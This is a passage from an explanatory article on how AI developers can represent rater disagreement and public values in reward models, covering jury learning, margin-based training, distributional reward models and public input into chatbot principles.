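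Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, is more flexible. As Coyne describes it, a model learns to predict how each rater would judge an item, and the developer then chooses which people or groups should decide, and in what proportions. For the care-home question, a developer could assemble a jury of nurses, carers and elderly people from the raters in its data, without asking them to judge every answer. This makes explicit whose values count. But the model can only predict the judgments of the kinds of people who took part, and its predictions for a group with few raters will be poor.

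### Keeping a record of disagreement

Instead of changing the pool, a developer can stop the reward model from treating a contested choice as a settled one. Padmakumar and colleagues changed the training so that the preferred answer must win by a larger margin when raters agree:

`margin = |votes for A - half the votes| / half the votes`

The margin is 1 if all ten votes favor the same response, 0.6 if eight do and 0 if the votes split evenly. Collecting ten human votes for each comparison would be expensive, so the researchers had a language model, Llama 3 70B, cast them. On questions with several acceptable answers, using these votes raised the reward model's correlation with the estimates of users' preferences from 0.57 to 0.63. The gain is small, was measured on 106 pairs, and relies on Llama's votes varying as people's would, which the researchers acknowledge is uncertain.

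Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. They tested this on Anthropic data in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When they mixed the two kinds of judgement without labelling them, the share of variation explained by the answers fell to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. The method thus detected that the choices reflected different standards, and it could presumably also detect differences in raters' values, though the experiment didn't test that.

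A cautious developer can then avoid answers that some raters would score very badly. In the same experiment, one version of the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on 32% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Judging each reply by the low end of its range cut this to 13% without making the model less accurate about helpfulness. For the care-home question, the same method might favour the answer that sets out both sides.

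Both methods work only if the data contains the disagreement. If eight out of ten lawyers prefer the safety answer, the margin is 0.6, even if the public is evenly split and the margin should be 0. If all ten prefer it, the reward model will be trained as if everyone agreed.

### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also consult the public about a chatbot's principles and leave the individual comparisons to others. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against a written list of principles. In Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative decides what goes on the list. OpenAI's collective alignment work in 2025 also sought public input on how models should behave.

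This is much cheaper than having a representative sample rate every answer, and it separates the choice of values from the skill of applying them. Lawyers could then judge whether an answer follows the public's principles, which is close to what they do with statutes. But principles can conflict, as Buyl and colleagues found. "Keep people safe" and "respect people's choices" would both probably win wide support, yet they support opposite answers about the care home. Unless the public also says which principle should win, that choice will be left to the rater or model that applies the list.

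A consultation can also mislead people about who is in charge. Coyne warns that a developer may advertise its raters as independent experts or representatives of the public while screening them for agreement with its own staff and overruling them when it likes. The raters then appear partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the developer kept most of the control. Outsiders could better judge who was in control if developers published the public's verdicts next to the rules they adopted and explained each difference.
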